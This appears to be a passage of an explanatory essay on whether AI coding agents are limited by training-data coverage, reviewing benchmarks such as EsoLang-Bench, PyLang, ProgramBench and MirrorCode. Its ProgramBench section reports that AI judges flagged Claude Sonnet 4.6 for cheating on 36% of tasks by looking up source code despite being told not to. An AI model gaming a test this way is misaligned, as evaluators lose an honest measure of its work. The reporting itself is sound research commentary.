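Each system had to rebuild six well-known Python projects, including scikit-learn and Django, from descriptions that disguised their names. In the ZeroRepo harness, OpenAI's o3-mini passed 69.7% of the tests. The same model passed between 2.6% and 6.0% in four other harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the stronger Claude Sonnet 4, passed 33.9%. The original projects passed only 81.0% under the same automatic procedure, so ZeroRepo came fairly close to the ceiling. Human graders who checked a comparison of ZeroRepo and Claude Code scored them at 62% and 33%.

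The feature catalogue might explain ZeroRepo's results if it supplied knowledge that the model lacked, so Luo and colleagues ran the system without it on the imitation of scikit-learn. The system covered 87.2% of the original's kinds of feature after 30 rounds, against 95.7% with the catalogue, and 97.9% after 40. Claude Code covered 59.6%. The graph clearly contributed more than the catalogue. But o3-mini must already have learned a good deal about what a machine-learning library contains. The experiment shows that a model can fail to assemble parts it has already learned and that a better plan can fix this, but not that the plan would work for a program whose features nobody has listed.

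Memory is a related problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In the tests of RepoFactory, the limit was 262,144 tokens, and the harness compacted the session at 80% of that, replacing the detailed record with a summary. Compacting lets an agent work for longer than its memory would allow, but the agent loses anything the summary leaves out unless it has also written it to a file. Unusual decisions are the most harmful to lose. If a summary of work on Karpathy's nanochat omitted that the project does without DDP, the model would probably go back to adding it.

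A third aid is to divide the work among several copies of the agent. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested three products that let a main agent decide when to start sub-agents. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Claude Opus 5, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code on Kimi K3. Each product attempted 354 tasks once with sub-agents and once without, and the 2,124 runs cost about $20,800. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the average share of tests passed when sub-agents were available.

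| Kind of task | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to existing projects (SWE-bench Verified) | −0.6 | −11.9 | −15.3 |
| Translating libraries into another language (RepoZero) | −0.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 |
| Building a library from a description (NL2Repo-Bench) | +2.6 | +3.8 | −6.6 |
| Rebuilding a command-line program (ProgramBench) | +4.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| Long series of dependent changes (LoopsBench) | +6.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 |

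Sub-agents did the most harm on small tasks and helped all three products only on LoopsBench, which has the largest tasks. The gains there are small and come from 28 tasks, each run once with sub-agents and once without. Across all tasks, Claude Code and Kimi Code completed significantly fewer with sub-agents, and Codex's slight improvement could be due to chance. Chance does affect the results, since on the repair tasks Codex with sub-agents solved nine that it had missed without them and missed nine that it had solved without them.

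Sub-agents also multiplied token use by 1.4 to 3.3 and slowed the work in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Codex used 7.7 million tokens per solved task when it worked alone and 24.1 million with sub-agents.

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents and found coordination failures in 650. In about a third of the failures, agents overwrote each other's files or otherwise disturbed a shared workspace. Most of the rest came from dividing the work badly or managing it badly once it had started.

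In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes it assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Time ran out with several commands missing, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. The time limit accounts for some of the poor results on ProgramBench, where Kimi Code and Claude Code used nearly all of their 40 minutes on average, with or without sub-agents.

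Sub-agents helped when they did separate parts of the work for the main agent to combine, tried rival solutions for it to choose from, or checked its work independently. In a set of security exercises, a sub-agent found a mathematical requirement that the main agent's method had missed, and the main agent corrected the method in time. Independent checking addresses the weakness in the error formula because a second agent may not share the first one's misunderstanding. It is less likely to help if both are copies of one model with the same habits.

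### Longer tasks with each generation

The broadest evidence for this side is the growth of time horizons, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tracked since 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then had models attempt the same ones.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results. The usual form assumes that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a fixed factor each time the task's length in human time doubles:

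log(odds) = a − b × log₂(human time).

The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model's odds of success are even, so it equals 2^(a/b). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, where the odds are four to one. If each doubling of task length halved the odds, a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours. Both horizons measure the length of the task, not how long the model works.

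In March 2025 the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. By the error formula, a horizon 27 times as long requires uncorrected errors to be 27 times rarer at each step, if the number of steps grows in proportion to human time. The measure doesn't separate the effects of larger models, training on tests, and agents that check their work better.

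Several analyses suggest that the pace of growth in models' time horizons is more reliable than the level. The level depends on how long people take, and METR has few timings for the longest tasks. In the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. It also found that excluding the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, although the high scores behind that difference seemed legitimate.

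*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

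Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens comparisons among early models, but it doesn't account for the growth since March 2025, which began at about an hour, above the range where difficulty was nearly constant.

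The 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a program can check, and the work it leaves out matters more for large and novel software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the same update, METR also tried models on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' new tests of AI ability useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar division when it analyzed whether progress has sped up. The three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because answers are easy to check.

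The measure also doesn't account for training data coverage. It ranks tasks by how long they take people, so a day's work on an ordinary web service counts the same as a day's work on a system unlike any in public code. The horizon could rise because models are learning to build new things or because they are getting better at long but familiar work.

Results from inside the companies suggest that everyday work is harder than the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which OpenAI's and Google's models succeed 80% of the time in the companies' own work with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Part of the gap may come from converting scores on another index into METR's units to produce the estimates. But the companies' work depends on existing code, colleagues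 and unstated requirements, much like the private billing system in the Real-SWE test.

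## Do models fail when the language or library is unfamiliar?

Programming languages offer a cleaner test of training data coverage than time horizons do. Researchers can give a model the same problem in two languages, one with millions of public projects and one with a few dozen. If training data is the limit, the gap in results should be wide, even in newer models. This tests only how models handle an unfamiliar language, since most of the problems are standard exercises.

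### Problems that are easy in Python

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) is an extreme version of this test, using five esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes and hardly ever use for real work. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single symbol. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid that the computer can read in any direction. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like the dialogue of a play, and Unlambda builds everything out of functions. In May 2026 GitHub listed 684,596 projects under the topic Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, so Python had between about 340 and 60,000 times as many projects as each of the esoteric languages.

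The benchmark has 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. A model solves a problem only if its program passes all six tests. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score among five models was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98. No model solved any Whitespace problem with any of the five prompting methods that Sharma and Chopra tried.

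The models had each language's full documentation in their prompts, and three solved examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average. Examples seem to help more when a language resembles a familiar one. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a few verified solutions in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.67% to 30.82% on Pyth, a language derived from Python.

The fall from 100% to 11% may not be due only to missing training data, because these languages are also difficult on purpose. Someone who has studied Brainfuck's eight commands for a week will still find it hard to write. The models also had little chance to experiment, since even the most generous set-up let them revise a program only up to five times after seeing what it did.

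### What an interpreter changes

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026), a follow-up, tested coding agents on the same problems. It left out Unlambda because that language's interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow. Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in one session. It could run its programs any number of times and keep files from one problem to the next. For each problem, it could submit three times to the six hidden tests, and it was told only how many had passed.

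The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved. For comparison, the last column gives the developers' own figures for SWE-bench Verified, the set of repairs to popular Python projects.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
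| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

GPT-5.4 solved none of the 80 Whitespace problems when it couldn't work as an agent, and all 80 when it could. Both experiments used the model's highest reasoning setting, so working as an agent made the difference. The model could make up during the session for whatever knowledge of Whitespace it lacked after training.

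Kimi K2.5 had the same interpreter and solved 11.3%, although it is within three points of the best agent in the table on SWE-bench Verified. So agents that perform similarly on familiar work can differ greatly on an unfamiliar language. This supports the view that training data limits the weaker models, whose skill at repairing Python projects did not carry over.

Sharma and colleagues limited the agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 local runs per problem and compared the results with unlimited runs. Opus 4.6 kept improving as the limit rose, while Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero. Opus 4.6 also solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the tokens that Sonnet 4.6 used.

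Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that GPT-5.4 was trained on languages like those in EsoLang-Bench. It was probably not trained on the benchmark itself, because OpenAI released the model on March 5, 2026 and the benchmark appeared later that month.

### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

The two strongest agents often solved Brainfuck and Befunge-98 problems by metaprogramming instead of writing either language directly. For example, they wrote Python programs that print Brainfuck. Their instructions didn't suggest this.

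Generating Brainfuck from Python helps because the programmer doesn't have to correct the arrows by hand when the memory layout changes. Suppose a Brainfuck program starts at memory cell 0 and has to move a number from cell 3 to cell 7, which is empty. The code is `>>>[->>>>+<<<<]`. The first three arrows go to cell 3. The loop in brackets subtracts one there, moves four cells right, adds one, and moves back, repeating until cell 3 holds zero. The code contains no names, so the programmer has to remember what each cell is for. If the program later needs another cell between those two, every run of arrows that crosses it becomes wrong. In Python, a function such as `move(3, 7)` can print this code for any two cells, so the programmer can change one number and print the program again.

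In one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first submitted a 1,884-byte program that it had written by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-byte program, which passed all six. The extra length hardly matters when nobody has to edit the program.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much this technique contributed by prohibiting it. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Putting the two experiments together shows what each kind of help was worth to GPT-5.4:

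| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Answer once, from the documentation | 2 |
| Revise its answer up to five times after seeing the results | 5 |
| Work as an agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Work as an agent, with generators allowed | 79 |

Ordinary trial and error raised the number of problems the model solved from 5 to 29, and generators added another 50. Banning generators mattered most on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, where programs are long and easy to break. Solutions in Whitespace and Shakespeare are often short or orderly enough to write directly.

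The generator can be written in languages other than Python. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems with a Python generator, 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. Opus 4.6 solved 64, 63 and 55, respectively.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the weaker agents failed because they had not thought of generators. They gave the agents written advice, drawn mainly from the sessions of Opus 4.6, to write a generator, build reusable pieces, test locally, and regenerate code instead of patching it. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without the advice. The agents then also received a small library of working Python helpers that assigned memory cells, did decimal arithmetic and printed numbers, but contained no solved problems. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64, as many as Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7.

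The middle agents could use a good set of tools but couldn't build one. For a company with an in-house language, this suggests that a few hundred lines of tested helper code may help an agent more than a longer manual. An expert or a stronger model may only have to write that code once.

### A language that no model has seen

Brainfuck has at least a couple of thousand public projects, so models may have seen it in training. To rule this out, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) invented a language, PyLang, in *Syntax Without Semantics*. It looks like JavaScript, with the same curly brackets and semicolons, but it has no "for" loops and no standard library. Programmers have to write even basic operations themselves, such as sorting a list or turning the text "42" into a number.

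The models attempted 352 problems, most from programming competitions, with the complete specification in their prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 58.0% in PyLang and 87.5% in Python. The gap was only slightly smaller for GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, which solved 51.1% in PyLang and 78.7% in Python.

Sonnet 4.5 usually found the right approach to a problem, even when its PyLang code failed. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues had another model judge whether pairs of solutions used the same algorithm, and it agreed with human reviewers 94% of the time. The PyLang solutions used the same algorithm as the Python ones in 78.6% of cases, compared with 80.2% for Java. On 112 problems, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in Python but failed in PyLang. About 75% of those failures were implementation errors, and only 16% came from choosing a different algorithm.

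Some of these faults look like the mistakes models made in ThonPy, the version of Python that counts from 1. Sonnet 4.5 kept writing expressions such as grid[i][j] after reading that PyLang does not allow them. With the specification alone, it solved 16.5% of the problems. Short examples of working PyLang raised that to 40.3%, and an explicit rule about the forbidden expression brought it to 58.0%. As with the Brainfuck helpers, working code helped more than a description of the language.

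PyLang programs are also longer because they can't use built-in functions, and longer programs have more room for mistakes. But Sonnet 4.5 trailed by 28 points even on the problems that needed few such functions.

The models had only one attempt and never ran their programs, which is an important limitation of the experiment. The forbidden expression caused 19% of the 112 failures, and running the program would have produced an error at once. In another 34%, the program used the right algorithm but printed the wrong answer, which an agent can often discover by trying an example. PyLang is very unlikely to be harder than Brainfuck, yet GPT-5.4 did far better in Brainfuck with an interpreter than in PyLang without one. We expect a strong agent to close most of the PyLang gap, although this experiment can't confirm it.

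Extra training did not close the gap between PyLang and Python. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues trained open Qwen 3 models on 2,250 solved problems in PyLang, and trained separate copies on the same problems in Python. The largest PyLang model went from 7.4% to 47.2%, and its syntax errors almost disappeared, but its Python counterpart reached 63.6%. Larger models improved in both languages, and by more in Python. Reinforcement learning on tests, tried with the two smaller models, added 1.7 to 2.9 points in PyLang and 2.8 to 6.3 in Python. Their explanation is that a model needs some successes to learn from. Gu and colleagues gave the same explanation for rare kinds of software, and these results give it some direct support, at least for small models.

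### New languages that people actually use

Gleam and MoonBit, unlike Brainfuck and PyLang, are languages that someone might choose for a product, but both are too new for older models to have learned. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, four models solved 0–1% of hard exercises in these two languages, which had practically no public code. On the easier HumanEval problems, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 97% in Python, which had 21.5 million public projects, and 80% in Racket, which had about 22,000. It solved only 5% in Gleam, which had 560 projects in March 2024, some months after the model's training data ended.

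The model's score fell 17 points when the amount of public code dropped a thousandfold, and 75 points with a much smaller further drop. This looks more like a threshold than a simple dependence on quantity, with a model needing to see enough of a language to learn its grammar before its general skill carries over. The results for Lua and R support this, because the models consistently did better in Lua, which is more like Python, even though R has nearly twice as many projects.

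Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors. They made up about two-thirds of the failures for GPT-4o, the best of the four models on these languages, and up to 90% for o3-mini in Gleam. In better-known languages, the share was typically below 10%. The study came out in June 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025, with no compiler to report these errors. Its near-zero scores therefore reflect what those models had learned in training, and are a poor guide to what an agent can do in Gleam today.

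The study also compared ways of teaching a model. Putting five similar examples in the prompt cut syntax errors by about 15%, and adding relevant passages of documentation cut them by 9%. More pretraining on the little public code available worked best, bringing scores on the hard exercises to about 15%. The researchers then took one of these models and transferred in the ability to follow instructions from another version of it, which raised the score above 25%.

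Newer agents with an interpreter do much better in moderately rare languages. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 100 competition problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, along with the tests. OCaml has far less public code than Python, yet four of the five models did about as well in it. However, OCaml took 1.28 to 1.69 times as many output tokens as Python, after adjusting for problem difficulty. Agents repeatedly wrote OCaml that didn't compile, and some wrote the solution in Python first and then translated it. One open model typically needed one step to produce a working program in Python and six in OCaml.

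This is probably the most useful result for someone choosing a language for a project. If an agent can run its code, thin coverage in the training data mainly makes the work more expensive. But the problems were short, and a 50% higher cost per step could turn into something worse in a large project, where the agent also has to keep track of what it is doing.

Cheap training can help too. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026) further trained small open models on Pharo, a language with about 2,000 public projects, compared with 26 million for Python. They used the public Pharo code that was recent and freely licensed. The resulting models were better at filling in missing pieces of Pharo programs than general models more than 60 times their size, and even the largest of them runs on a laptop. Supporters of the training-data view can count this as evidence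 that coverage of a language matters more than model size, at least for completing code. It also suggests that a company can train a model on its own language for a modest price.

### Libraries that are missing or have changed

Few companies have their own language, but nearly all of them depend on libraries. Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *ARBench*, wanted to know whether models understand the algorithms inside a library or only remember how to call it. Their 300 tasks ask for machine-learning algorithms without the libraries that normally supply them. In Python, for instance, fitting a straight line to data takes two or three lines with the library scikit-learn. In ARBench, the model has to calculate the coefficients itself from the formula

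θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where *X* holds the inputs and *y* the results to predict. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 66.3% of the tasks. On the hard tasks, no model reached 30%.

Liu and colleagues concluded that models rely on memorized library calls. But more than half of the tasks came from textbooks and popular GitHub projects that implement these same algorithms from scratch. Public code covers those tasks well, so missing training data is unlikely to have caused the failures. The models probably failed because long numerical programs are easy to get slightly wrong, especially in one attempt without running them. The models tested were also from 2025 or earlier.

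Libraries that change are a harder problem, because the training text contains every version at once. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on functions that stayed the same across those versions and 86.1% on functions that appeared, disappeared or changed. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3% and 82.4%.

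Stating the version in the prompt did not change accuracy, even though the models adjusted their answers in response. They had learned that versions differ but not which functions belong to which version. Describing what the needed function does, without naming it, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

The gap is narrowing. When the models had to name a PyTorch function from its description, GPT-4.1 scored 25 points lower on changing functions than on stable ones, and GPT-5.5 scored 8 points lower. Model size alone didn't account for the narrowing. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models scored higher on everything, but their scores fell just as steeply towards the newest versions.

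Cipollone and colleagues gave the models no tools, arguing that an agent looks something up when it notices a gap in its knowledge, usually because a program has failed. But an old function often still works in a new version, perhaps more slowly or with a slightly different result. The program then runs without an error, and the agent has no reason to open the documentation.

Giving a model the documentation may not be enough either. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 changes that about eight Python libraries made after the tested models' training data ended. Each model was told about a change and asked for a working example. When a model used the new function, its code ran 42.55% of the time with a short description of the change and 66.36% of the time with the full documentation as well. Most of the models were small and all were old, so current ones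 would surely do better. Karpathy noticed the same tendency to fall back on an older habit in nanochat.

### A way round the limit, or proof of it?

Results with generators can support either side of the dispute. GPT-5.4 solved 79 Brainfuck problems by writing Python and only 29 by writing Brainfuck. Someone who thinks training data sets the limit can argue that the model never became competent in Brainfuck and instead worked in a language it knew. The results with JavaScript and Rust are consistent with this argument, since both languages have plenty of public code. Agents that draft their OCaml in Python seem to be doing the same thing on a smaller scale.

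The other side can answer that people also work this way. Hardly anyone writes machine instructions by hand. Programmers write C or Rust and let a compiler produce the instructions, and this doesn't mean they can't program a computer. A Brainfuck generator is a small compiler, and an agent can build one only after working out exactly how Brainfuck behaves. Experience with Python helps organize that work, but it doesn't tell the agent how to lay out Brainfuck's memory. Public code probably includes some Brainfuck compilers that a model could remember, which weakens this reply a little.

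The reply seems right that the strongest agents can deliver a working program in a language they have barely seen, at least for short problems with an interpreter at hand. Even the 29 problems that GPT-5.4 solved without a generator are many more than the 2 it solved from the documentation, so it learned to write some Brainfuck during the session. This contradicts the strong form of the training-data view, in which scores stay low however capable the model and its tools become.

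A weaker claim, that models are much better at expressing a solution in a familiar language, still holds. How much this matters depends on what the user needs. If the program only has to run, a Python generator is fine. If people have to read and maintain the program, as they do with Ada in an aircraft, a generated file of 24,500 bytes is no use as source code. The team would have to maintain the generator instead, and might not be allowed to, so the score without generators is the relevant one for them. Sharma and colleagues banned generators for only two models, and repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether this weakness is going away.

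The workaround also needs a way to detect mistakes. Brainfuck interpreters are exact, so a wrong program fails a good test immediately, but a call to an outdated function may cause no trouble for months.

These experiments also change only the language or library around a problem with a known solution, so none of them tests other kinds of novelty, such as the unfamiliar combination that caused trouble in nanochat.

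## Can models build whole programs from nothing?

The exercises in rare languages were short, and each had a known solution. By contrast, an agent writing a whole program from an empty folder has to decide how to divide the program up, make the parts fit together and get hundreds of small behaviors right. If public code covers pieces of software well but whole systems hardly at all, agents should struggle with this task.

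Between December 2025 and October 2026, researchers published five benchmarks that test whether models can build whole programs from scratch. Each task is based on an existing open-source program. The agent never sees the original code, and its program is judged by whether it behaves like the original. The best scores at publication ranged from 0% to 88%, mostly because the benchmarks differ in what the agent may look at, how long it works and how they score nearly correct programs.

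### Starting from a written description

In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) had agents rebuild 104 Python libraries, selected from projects of 300 to 120,000 lines. For each library, the agent gets an empty folder and one document, which averages 18,800 tokens. The document lists the original project's files and describes every class and function the library must offer, including input names, because the original project's tests use those names. The agent therefore writes all the code but is given much of the design. It can take any number of steps, and its score is the average share of the original tests that pass.

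Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in December 2025, with 40.2%. No model passed every test on more than five of the 104 libraries.

Many agents failed because they stopped too early. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not declare the task finished in 84.5% of cases. It tended to set up part of the library, ask whether it should continue and wait for an answer, which nobody gives in an automatic test. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 instead declared tasks finished too early, doing so within 100 turns in 49.0% of them. Agents that kept going made other errors. Some wrote correct functions in a package that Python couldn't load, because a file was missing or the parts referred to each other incorrectly. Others wrote functions that took different inputs from those the tests used. Weaker agents spent long stretches opening folders without changing anything, or edited repeatedly without running the code, so mistakes accumulated.

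Little of this looks like a lack of Python knowledge. The agents managed a long job badly, which developers can train them to do better, and scores nearly doubled within a year. In November 2026, *From Repositories to Training Environments* listed GPT-5.5 at 45.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 75.3%. Those models may have run in other harnesses, but that can't account for much of a 35-point gain, because Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% in all three harnesses that Ding and colleagues tried.

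### Starting from a running program

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks in which an agent must rebuild an existing program. The agent gets the user documentation and a compiled copy that it can run but not read, and it chooses the language and structure itself. To find out how the program handles an odd input, it has to try that input. The original programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635, and include the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the web language PHP.

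Another agent, which could read the source code, made the hidden tests by running each original program on many inputs and recording the outputs. This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. Yang, Lieret and colleagues threw out tests that a dummy program could pass. The agent being tested has six hours and 1,000 steps, with no internet access, and solves a task only if its program passes every test. When the researchers allowed internet access and told the models not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code.

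In early May 2026, none of nine models solved any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%). *ProgramBench original results* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's tables from May 10, still shows no solved program. Two days later, Lieret (2026) reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved one program at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python.

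Scores then rose quickly. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks on models itself, recorded 2%, or 4 of 200 programs, in June (Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026)) and 7%, or 14 programs, in September (Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026)). A mirror of the company's table showed 19%, or 38 programs, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, but the mirror is the only source for that figure.

Anthropic's safeguards make the Fable models refuse some requests, and Vals AI let another Claude model answer in their place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes a chart that puts the substitution rate for Fable 5 on ProgramBench at 100%. Fable 5's 2% score may therefore reflect the substitute, Claude Opus 4.8, as much as Fable 5. Vals AI also used substitutes for Fable 5.1, so the rise in scores is real but reflects Anthropic's models together more than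 any one of them.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, has a similar design and produced much better results. Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, presented preliminary findings in April as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The full benchmark followed in June, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced it as a way to find the largest software project AI can complete on its own. It has 25 target programs, including small Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. As in ProgramBench, the agent works offline with the documentation and can run the original program but not read its code. It can also see 66% of the tests on average, and has a tool that scores its current code against them without ending the session. Its output must match the original's exactly on every test, including the hidden ones.

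Models produced a perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs and a run above 99% on four more. The best-known case is gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands for handling evolutionary trees in biology. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, while an engineer without AI would need a roughly estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Gotree is not among the 17 because even the best versions fail one of its 2,001 tests, which covers changing date annotations.

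Clark (2026), quoting the MirrorCode paper, reports that Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, an interpreter for a configuration language. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task* gives the original's length as 61,461 lines. In April, Opus 4.6 had failed at it with a budget of a billion tokens, worth about $550. Models had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. They also struggled with giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, which checks whether emails come from their stated sender.

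### Why the two results seemed to clash

Findings published in April 2026 indicated that AI could do weeks of programming on its own, but a May test of nine models found that AI couldn't rebuild even the smallest program in a set of 200. The April findings rested largely on Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked second in the May test, behind Opus 4.7.

The size of the programs doesn't resolve this, because in May the models failed on ProgramBench's programs of a few hundred lines as well as on very large ones such as FFmpeg.

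All-or-nothing scoring explains part of it. Suppose a rebuilt program has the same probability *p* of passing each test, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 770 tests, the median number in ProgramBench, is p⁷⁷⁰, which is about 0.04% if *p* is 99% and 46% if *p* is 99.9%. The true odds are better because real tests aren't independent, and one missing feature can fail twenty of them together. Even so, a program that almost anyone would call finished can easily score zero. MirrorCode uses the same strict threshold, but Epoch AI could also point to gotree as a success with one test failing. ProgramBench's headline measure would count that run as a failure.

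The visible tests probably matter more. Several tests often cover the same rule of a program. If each test has a 66% chance of being visible, a rule that only one test covers has a 34% chance of being hidden from the agent. That chance falls to 12% with two tests and 4% with three. The agent in MirrorCode therefore sees a test for nearly every rule that more than one test covers, while the agent in ProgramBench has to think of each case itself.

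When Ding and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tests for the Python libraries, its average rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries it completed rose from 3 to 18. For libraries of 4,000 lines or more, the average rose less, from 25.1% to 35.6%. An agent can learn from a failing test what is wrong, but this helps less when the difficulty is keeping a large library consistent.

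The amount spent on each program may also matter. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench program and $251 on gotree, which is about twice as long as the median ProgramBench program. Epoch AI argues that many benchmarks allow $1 to $10 for work that would take a person weeks. But Yang, Lieret and colleagues concluded that the limits on time and steps weren't holding the models back, because the agent submitted its program voluntarily in 98.1% of their runs.

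That is right about most runs, but it doesn't explain why the agents stopped so early. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls per program, at a cost of $0.33, and typically wrote nearly all its code in a single step. An agent with no failing test has little evidence that its work is unfinished. The six-hour limit would also have cut off the 14-hour gotree run, so it would have mattered for the larger programs if the agents had worked on them as hard.

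The ProgramBench agents had the original program, which would have shown them the right output for any input they tried. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen in each case. The agents used 23% to 34% of their steps to probe the program, but evidently tried too few of the right inputs. So the May result shows a weakness in working out what to check, and is weaker evidence about whether a model can write a program of that size. A company replacing an old tool can work around this weakness by recording a few thousand real inputs and outputs and giving most of them to the agent as tests.

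### The same programs in Go and in Ada

MirrorCode also tests agents in less familiar languages on programs longer than an exercise. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI has agents write each of the 15 medium and large programs in two languages, generally Go, a common choice for command-line tools, and Ada, a low-resource language. An agent gets three attempts in each language, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

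Secondhand reports in August 2026 put Claude Fable 5 at 64% in Go and 61% in Ada. Each language had 45 attempts, three at each of 15 programs, so the gap amounts to one or two attempts and could easily be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly 30 points lower in the invented language PyLang, but it had one try and couldn't run its code. With a compiler and days to work, Fable 5 showed almost no penalty for using the less common language. This is strong evidence against the prediction that scores depend on the amount of public code even in the newest models.

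The Ada result may not carry over to every language. Ada is old, precisely documented and strict, so its compiler rejects many mistakes that other languages let through, which helps an agent that learns from error messages. Agents might do worse in a language with poor documentation and a less strict compiler. Success rates also don't measure effort, so the Ada versions may have taken more work, as OCaml did in the competition problems.

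### Short tasks with a strict pass mark

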